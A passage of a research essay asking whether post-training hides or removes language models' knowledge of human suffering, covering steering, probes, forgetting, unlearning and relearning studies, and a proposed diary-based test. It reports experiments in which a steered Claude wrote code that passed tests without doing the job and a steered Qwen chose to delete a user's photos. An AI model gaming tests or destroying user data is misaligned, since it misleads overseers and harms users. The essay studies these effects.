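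Gekhman and colleagues tested no base models, so their results don't show that tuning hid any of these facts. Base models may also represent facts that their answers don't show. But the definition could be useful for studying knowledge about suffering, whether or not testimony conveys how pain feels. For the woman whose sister went dancing, the candidate answers might include "she stayed in bed and wasn't surprised" and "she felt fine and forgot about lunch", and researchers could use patients' accounts to judge which are right. If a probe ranked the answers equally well in the base and tuned models, but the tuned model's own probabilities ranked them worse, tuning would have hidden the pattern. This test is harder to apply to suffering because different answers can be right for different patients. Gekhman and colleagues deliberately chose questions with only one right answer, such as who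 someone's spouse is.

### Pain that models don't report

A model can also fail to report a state that researchers induced. Ferrara added the pain direction to the activity of three tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5) while they worked on neutral tasks. Ferrara then asked them whether anything had changed and whether it was pain, sadness, fear, something without emotion, or nothing. Because the added direction also changed the models' answers to the tasks, Ferrara repeated the question with the same text but without the direction. If a model could report its state, it should answer more accurately with the direction than from the text alone.

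The models almost never named the pain. Ferrara tried three wordings, each with the direction added at four strengths, on the two smaller models and a retrained version of the smaller Qwen. In 35 of the 36 combinations, the model named pain in none of its 120 trials. In the other, Llama named it four times with the direction added and three times from the text alone. The larger Qwen didn't name it in any of 2,880 trials with an added direction. When Ferrara kept the direction active during both the question and the answer, at about the strength that *The Pain Axis* used, models named pain at most 1.9% of the time.

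But the models' internal activity did contain the information. A probe that read this activity just before the answer distinguished injected pain from injected sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% for a probe that used only the text. Ferrara then trained a small add-on to the models on 80 tasks, using text that was identical whether or not a direction was present. After this training, the two smaller models and the larger Qwen correctly named the injected pain in all 40 new tasks.

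This pattern closely fits the definition of hidden knowledge. The state is missing from the model's ordinary answers, but a probe can detect it and brief training is enough to make it appear in them. Training assistants to deny having feelings may not fully explain its absence, because the retrained Qwen had learned to stop giving such denials and still hardly ever named pain. With one wording, it mostly reported a pattern without emotional character, even when Ferrara had added nothing.

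The add-on may have taught the models something new rather than giving them access to what they already knew. Ferrara trained another version of the add-on on six directions and tested it on five others. With the wording used in training, Qwen named the five new directions correctly at most 6% of the time, and Llama never did. Qwen called injected sadness "pain" in every trial. The models had learned names for particular directions but had no general ability to report their own state. If knowledge about suffering were hidden in this way, developers might have to train a model separately for each thing they wanted it to say. The practical difference between hidden and removed knowledge would then be smaller than it looks.

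The experiment also tests knowledge of human lives only indirectly. Ferrara put the state into the model and asked the model about itself. To answer the woman's question about her sister, a model has to recall something from pretraining and apply it to somebody else. It could do that well even if it couldn't report anything about its own activity. When Ferrara showed the steered answers to a model without any added direction, it often recognised the emotion in them, naming pain in 15% to 79% of cases at the highest strength. Ferrara also tested no base models, so the models' failure to report the state may have nothing to do with tuning.

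### Does a model use what a probe can read?

A probe can find information in a model's activity that the model doesn't use. Ferrara followed the added directions to the last layer of Llama, which directly produces the model's answer. A probe could still tell which direction was present with 99.5% accuracy, yet the probability of answering "pain" hardly changed. Similarly, when a tuned model reads a widow's message, its activity might distinguish regret from sadness without that distinction affecting the reply.

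*The Pain Axis* tested whether models use the pain direction by removing it from their weights, so that no layer could write along it, and repeating the conversations in which users were hostile to the model. The replies stayed essentially the same in 24 of the 25 models. The exception was the smallest tuned Gemma, which sometimes took the hostility for a joke. This is some evidence that most models don't rely on the direction in such conversations, but they had shown little distress before the removal, so there was little to change. The test used only conversations hostile to the model, so it doesn't show whether removing the fear or negative-emotion direction would make replies to a grieving user worse.

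Internal measurements can also miss information that a model has and uses. Before building their own direction, the same researchers tried a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activity into separate features with labels such as "pain and discomfort". None of the 110 features they examined tracked pain reliably, even though the same models completed every sentence about physical pain with "Pain". If a probe failed to find the pattern of good and bad days in a tuned model, the model might still have the pattern in a form that the probe couldn't read.

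Steering gives better evidence about what can affect behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude programming tasks that it couldn't solve honestly and varied the strength of the "desperate" direction. Claude cheated, by writing code that passed the tests without doing the job, in about 5% of attempts when they suppressed the direction and about 70% when they strengthened it. In one such attempt, the text contained no clear sign of desperation. An emotion direction can therefore affect what a model does without showing in its words, so a calm reply to someone in distress doesn't prove that no such direction is active.

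Steering with the pain direction also affects a model's choices. In *The Pain Axis*, researchers first retrained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model so that it wouldn't simply deny having feelings. They then offered it two buttons, one that would delete a user's poems and photos of their children and one that did nothing. The model never chose deletion without steering, but chose it 13% of the time when steered with a random direction and 75% with the pain direction. When the alternative button turned on a lamp, the model chose deletion in 83% of trials with the pain direction and 10% with the sadness direction. Ferrara obtained similar figures.

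The steered model may have been confused more than malicious when it made these choices. On a set of similar choices, it often named the harmful button both when the researchers asked which was better and when they asked which was worse. The pain direction is also active when users insult or gaslight the model, but without steering, the model never chose to delete the photos in 560 choices after such conversations. A direction may have quite different effects under strong steering than in ordinary use.

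The closest of these experiments to a conversation about suffering involves a user who believes their paintings predict disasters and is now afraid to paint. Without steering, Claude gently disagreed and suggested talking to someone about the anxiety. With the "loving" direction strengthened, it told the user to treat the paintings as a gift. With the "calm" direction weakened, it told them in capital letters to see a psychiatrist immediately. The model's knowledge of anxiety and delusions was presumably the same each time, but its advice was very different. Post-training also changes how active such directions are, though perhaps less than this steering did, so it could change much of what a model tells a frightened or grieving person without removing anything the model learned.

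## What does tuning erase, and how could one tell?

Models lose some correct answers during post-training. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compared nearly 30 models before and after further training, on about 100 sets of questions. Its results are the strongest evidence of loss so far, but some of the lost answers may be recoverable, and none of the questions came from people's accounts of suffering.

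### Losses behind a rising score

Studies of forgetting usually compare a model's average score before and after training, and an average can hide losses. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly before tuning and 610 afterwards. It seems to have lost nothing. But it may have lost 50 of its earlier answers and gained 60 others, and a new answer about algebra is no use to someone who needed an old one about grief. Harmon and colleagues therefore count forgetting question by question:

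F = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ question i right before and wrong after ]

They count gains in the same way. In the example, forgetting is 5% and the gain is 6%.

Some of the answers a model loses after tuning may have been lucky guesses. If the 1,000 questions have four options each and the model guesses whenever it doesn't know, its 400 wrong answers before tuning imply about 133 lucky guesses among the 600 right ones. Harmon and colleagues multiply the number of lucky guesses by the share of questions the model gets wrong after tuning, here 39%, and subtract the result from the number of lost answers. Subtracting 52 from 50 leaves less than nothing, so they would put forgetting at zero. If guessing never worked on the test, all 50 lost answers would be real losses.

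This correction may be too small, because a question that the model answered by guessing the first time is more likely than average to go wrong the next time. But one of the pairs suggests that the remaining error isn't large. Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model whose extra reinforcement learning seems to have changed it very little, lost only 1.3% of answers.

These are the corrected shares of answers lost and gained when developers turned two base models into their ordinary tuned versions:

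| Category | Llama 3.1 8B: lost | Llama 3.1 8B: gained | Qwen 2.5 32B: lost | Qwen 2.5 32B: gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 25.3% | 3.9% | 15.2% | 3.0% |
| Knowledge | 20.6% | 10.8% | 15.3% | 7.7% |
| Language, including social situations | 10.4% | 8.9% | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Liberal arts, including psychology | 7.6% | 9.8% | 5.3% | 4.6% |
| Science and technology, including medicine | 5.9% | 15.1% | 4.4% | 9.5% |
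| Multiple-choice maths | 7.3% | 19.3% | 4.5% | 15.9% |
| All categories | 10.8% | 11.4% | 6.7% | 8.2% |

The losses in culture and knowledge are large. Llama's accuracy on culture questions, corrected for guessing, fell from 79.1% to 46.2%. But "culture" covers only two tests, one about sport and one about recommending films, and "knowledge" includes counting objects and a reading test as well as trivia. The questions closest to suffering are probably those on medicine, ageing, psychology and social situations. The categories that contain them had smaller losses, and in science and technology the models gained at least twice as many correct answers as they lost.

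Harmon and colleagues reported the peaks in culture and knowledge in the first version of their paper, in October 2025, and kept them in the final version. But the conference's abstract for *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* describes forgetting as "minimal", which is hard to reconcile with a loss of 25% in one category.

Larger Qwen models lost fewer answers overall (8.5% at 3 billion parameters, 6.7% at 32 billion). In the knowledge category, though, the smallest model lost 6.8% and the largest 15.3%, so larger models don't reliably lose less. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't show how much of the loss came from safety tuning.

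### A lost answer may still be in the model

Harmon and colleagues point out that their measure can reflect a failure to draw out knowledge the model still has. Some models they tested had stopped answering in the expected form. One trained on code refused to answer with a letter when the options were numbers, and others put the right answer inside code. The researchers used another model to find such answers, which made some extreme results less extreme but did not change the overall trends.

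The prompts also differed. Base models saw a few worked examples before each question, while tuned models got only instructions. This could matter a lot for a test like the one about sport, where examples may show how strictly to judge. When the researchers tested code-trained base models without worked examples, the apparent forgetting was much larger than with them. A few examples can't restore facts that are gone from the weights, so the models still had much of the knowledge they seemed to have lost.

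*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes research on "spurious forgetting", in which part of a model's measured decline was a recoverable loss of its ability to perform the task. Keeping the model's lowest layers fixed during training largely prevented this loss. The survey also cites a study in which repeated instruction tuning damaged domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, so it doesn't treat all forgetting as spurious.

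Some losses after tuning are harder to explain by the format of an answer. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared how well base and tuned models predict existing text, a task that requires no particular format. The models were Llama 2 and an early OLMo, and the text came from nine collections, including Wikipedia, news stories and conversations with assistants. The tuned models predicted the text less well than their base models did, even on the kind of text that developers use in post-training.

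A tuned model might do badly at predicting words only because it is overconfident. To check this, Li and colleagues had Llama 2 guess the last word of narrative passages and counted the wrong words it ranked above the right one. Overconfidence alone wouldn't change this ranking. The 7-billion-parameter base model ranked an average of 7.6 wrong words above the right one, and its tuned version ranked 10.0. The base model's first guess was right 68.4% of the time, and the tuned model's 56.7%. At 70 billion parameters, the first guesses were right almost equally often (67.6% for the base model and 66.5% for the tuned one), but the tuned model still ranked more wrong words above the right one.

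Li and colleagues then trained the base and tuned models further on each collection, and the tuned models still predicted the text less well than the base models did. This is the best evidence against the view that tuning only hides things. It doesn't show that anything is permanently lost, because the tuned models were being compared with base models that were also improving from the extra training. More training might have closed the gap. The models are also old, and none of the collections consists of testimony about suffering.

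*CapTrack* (2026) found that most earlier studies of forgetting test only a small fraction of the abilities that matter when people use a model. A model could keep every answer that Harmon and colleagues checked and still lose what it learned about how a widow spends her first Sunday alone.

### How much does it take to get knowledge back?

Whether knowledge is hidden or removed depends on the effort of recovering it, so it would help to have a unit of effort. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* supplies one. The researchers define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on it. If the program may use a model, the definition becomes

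C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Here T is the task, δ is the score to reach, θ is the model's weights, and P_θ is a program P that can run the model. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or the weights of a small adapter, and all of these count towards its length, but standard software doesn't. The information the model holds about the task is the length of the shortest program that reaches δ without the model, minus the length of the shortest one that reaches it with the model.

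The researchers searched for short programs for three base models. These are some of the lengths they found:

| Base model and task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, school maths | about 545 bytes | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B, English to French | about 500 bytes | 34.4 BLEU (22.6 before) |
| Olmo 3 7B, school maths | about 625 kilobytes | 67.6%, its best |
| Olmo 3 7B, following instructions | about 3 megabytes | 68.5%, its best |
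| SmolLM3 3B, school maths | about 6 gigabytes | 58.4%, its best |

BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one. A model can need no more added information than a short paragraph of text to reach a good score, but thousands or even millions of times as much to reach its best score. After post-training, using programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference to scores on the maths and instruction tests. Post-training had made these abilities far easier to reach, but its data included training examples for both tests, which could explain part of the effect.

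Developers want all of these abilities. The researchers didn't apply their measure to knowledge that tuning might have hidden, but it extends naturally to that question. The task could be to read a patient's diary and choose which of two continuations the patient wrote, with the base model's score as the target. If the tuned model reaches that score with a kilobyte of added information, tuning only hid the knowledge, but if it needs almost as much information as a program would need without the model, tuning removed it. Partial losses would require an amount in between.

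Such a test would have to cover hundreds of patterns, so that writing them all down would take a long program. A short program could supply a single pattern by adding it to the prompt. For example, the sentence "People with chronic pain often spend the day after a good day in bed" is only about 70 bytes long, and adding it would appear to recover the pattern even in a model that had never learned it. But if a short program improved the model's answers on most of the hundreds of patterns at once, it could hardly have supplied the knowledge itself.

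The other difficulty is that nobody can compute the shortest program. The researchers can only report the shortest they have found, so a long one may mean that knowledge is missing or that they searched badly. They also cannot reliably estimate how long the program would have to be without any model. A more practical baseline would be a model that never read patients' accounts, since it would at least start with the same command of English.

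### What happens when developers try to delete knowledge

Some researchers want to remove knowledge from models, usually because it could help someone cause serious harm. Their methods, known as unlearning, show how hard it is to remove knowledge even when that is the goal.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One raises the model's prediction error on the unwanted facts, one disrupts its internal activity when the subject comes up, and one trains it on wrong answers. The facts included the years of 20th-century events, where knowing one date hardly helps in working out another. After applying unlearning to all the facts, they retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on 157 others. The retraining could hardly have taught the model these 157, so any it recovered had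 probably remained in the weights.

Deeb and Roger measured recovery by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy on the 157 facts by the original model's, after retraining both. For facts learned in pretraining, the ratio was at least 88% with every method. The ratio somewhat overstates recovery, because the questions were multiple choice and a model that knew nothing would still get some right. If the original model scored 65% on four-option questions, guessing would give a ratio of 38%. Even so, most of the knowledge was clearly still there.

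The retraining doesn't have to involve the unlearned subject. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) found that 1,000 steps of training on general web text restored unlearned biology knowledge to about its original level, and that 100 steps were usually enough. The researchers concluded that the methods they tested mostly teach a model a filter that stops it from answering. One possible explanation, from *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), is that unlearning mainly changes the dominant components of a model's internal activity, and later training easily reverses those changes. The paper's new method, which works on the minor components, made recovery harder.

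Deletion is possible, then, but it tends to damage more than its target. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing methods either harmed the model well beyond the targeted knowledge or left knowledge that could be recovered by changing the emphasis in the prompt.

Leaving text out of pretraining is more durable than unlearning, especially when developers remove individual tokens rather than whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers retrained models of 1.8 billion parameters to restore a missing ability. Models pretrained without whole documents needed 1.5 times as much training text as models that had learned and then "unlearned" the ability, and models pretrained without individual tokens needed 13 times as much. The gap between unlearning and filtering grew with model size.

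*DETER* filtered documents and also actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. At every model size, this combination more than doubled resistance to later retraining compared with either filtering alone or unlearning.

These results suggest that filtering the training corpus is more likely to leave a lasting gap in what a model learns from testimony than anything developers do afterwards. If a blocklist has removed most accounts of childhood abuse, retraining on other subjects won't supply what they contained. But if the model learned that content and safety tuning only made it less likely to repeat it, a little retraining will probably reverse the change.

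### Does ordinary tuning delete even less?

If methods designed to delete knowledge mostly fail, then small amounts of tuning that isn't aimed at deletion probably delete even less. For example, Harmon and colleagues tested Qwen models that had been trained on small sets of worked reasoning, and found that the models had lost between 2.6% and 7.7% of their answers.

But people who develop unlearning methods try to protect everything else the model knows. Deeb and Roger's main comparison excludes results where accuracy on other material fell by more than 5%. Developers of assistants also protect the abilities they measure, such as maths, coding and answering exam questions, but few measure whether a model can predict how a grieving person will spend the evening. Post-training could damage that ability without anyone noticing. Some unlearning methods do wider harm, which shows that further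 training can damage a model badly.

Post-training also lasts much longer than unlearning, and long reinforcement learning is the most serious worry. A model that spends weeks solving maths problems gets no reward for remembering anything about grief, and each update changes weights it may need for both. Harmon and colleagues' results are fairly reassuring. QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning to reason, lost 5.4% of its base model's answers, while the ordinary tuned version of the same base lost 6.7%. Across the reasoning models, reinforcement learning and imitation led to similar amounts of forgetting.

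The range of subjects in the training mattered more. A Llama model trained on a large set of maths problems lost 28.8% of its answers, including half of its answers about culture, whereas a 32-billion-parameter model trained on a broader mix lost 2.9%. Part of the difference may come from model size and answer format. How far training moves a model's weights is a poor predictor of how many answers it loses. OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter model, lost 12.6% of its answers even though training moved its weights by only 1.8% of their overall size. Its successor, OpenThinker3, moved by about 20% and lost 8.4%.

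So these results don't refute the argument, but they don't cover the largest commercial models, which probably go through far more reinforcement learning. Outside researchers can't compare those models with their base versions.

A theory about why tuning is so easy to undo gives the argument some support. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that models are "elastic" and tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. They compare the sets of text that a model has trained on to springs joined end to end. If further training pulls on the model, then for each set i

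|Dᵢ| · ΔKLᵢ ≈ the same constant

where |Dᵢ| is the size of the set and ΔKLᵢ is how much further the model's predictions move from it. If the pretraining text is 1,000 times as large as the tuning data, the model's fit to the tuning data should change 1,000 times as much.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. The models that had seen more positive reviews turned negative faster at first, and then the change slowed. The same happened with safe answers followed by unsafe ones, and the effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But the second round of training taught the opposite behaviour directly, so a return to pretrained behaviour would be hard to distinguish from ordinary learning. The experiment also measured only tone and safety, not whether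 any lost knowledge came back.

If the theory is right, what a model learned from pretraining text as a whole resists change like a very stiff spring, but the accounts of any one rare illness are a tiny part of that text and may be much smaller than the tuning data. If each small set of accounts behaved like its own spring, further training would distort a model's knowledge of the rarest conditions most. That prediction may not hold, because the theory assumes that the sets are independent, and accounts of illness share a great deal with other writing about everyday life.

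### A direct test

None of these studies measured what tuning does to knowledge about suffering, but researchers could do so with models and methods that already exist.

Researchers would first need accounts of suffering that no model has been trained on. People with chronic pain, people in chemotherapy and people who have lost a partner could write new diaries for the study, with their consent. The same people would also write about ordinary matters, such as moving house or a car that won't start. Tuned models may predict all informal writing less well than base models do, and the ordinary diaries would show how much of any difference on the diaries about suffering comes from that.

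Olmo 3 would be a good model to test, because its developers released a version from every stage of training. The comparison should start from a checkpoint saved before they added instruction data to the base model's training. It should also include a version tuned without safety examples, like the one in *Tulu 3*, because otherwise one couldn't tell whether safety tuning or another part of post-training had removed what the model learned.

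For each diary, the researchers would calculate the model's loss L, which is the average penalty per token that developers also use in pretraining. The quantity of interest is how much worse tuning makes the predictions on diaries of suffering, S, than on ordinary ones, O:

E = [L_tuned(S) − L_base(S)] − [L_tuned(O) − L_base(O)]

Suppose the base model's loss is 2.80 on the pain diaries and 2.70 on the ordinary ones, and the tuned model's losses are 3.25 and 3.05. Tuning has raised the loss by 0.45 on pain and 0.35 on ordinary life, so E, the difference between these increases, is 0.10. The researchers would next train a small adapter for each model on other people's ordinary diaries, which never mention illness. If E fell to zero, the tuned model would only have needed to relearn the diary style. If both models wrote like diarists and E stayed at 0.10, the tuned model would have regained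 the style but not the knowledge of pain.

To tell whether tuning hid or removed what a model learned about suffering, researchers could train adapters on accounts of suffering, a few at a time. They would also need a control model that never read such accounts, to measure how many it takes to teach the subject from nothing. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) provides a template in its family of 6.9-billion-parameter models, which differ in how strictly the researchers filtered the pretraining text. The control model would go through the same post-training as the others. If it needed 5,000 accounts of chronic pain to match the base model and the tuned model needed 50, tuning would have hidden the knowledge. If the tuned model needed 4,000, tuning would have removed most of it.

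The control model also helps rule out the possibility that an adapter teaches what it seems to uncover. The same doubt applies to Eeyore's retraining and Ferrara's trained pain reporters. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses the same comparison to define successful unlearning, under which harmless retraining shouldn't bring back a subject in a model that never learned it. If the ordinary diaries helped the control model with pain as much as the tuned one, they would have taught both models something or revealed the answers.

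Average loss is a crude measure, because most of the words in a diary have little to do with illness. Before running the models, researchers could ask readers with the writer's condition to mark passages that an outsider wouldn't have expected, such as the one where the writer leaves the kitchen because of the onions. The researchers would then calculate E for those passages alone.

Loss also doesn't measure whether a model can use its knowledge when it writes. So each model should continue the diaries, and people who have had the experience should judge these continuations mixed with the real ones, without knowing who or what wrote each. They would rate what happens in a continuation separately from how well it reads, because a fluent continuation can still get the illness wrong. Several people would have to judge each one, since two patients can disagree about what seems accurate and both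 be right. A second group of judges, without the experience, would help show whether the tuned model is writing what outsiders imagine, which would be the case if this group liked its diaries and the patients didn't.

Alternatively, the control model might do about as well as the base model from the start. In that case, medical texts, novels and posts by relatives would have taught both models much the same things, and patients' own accounts would have added little for tuning to hide or remove.
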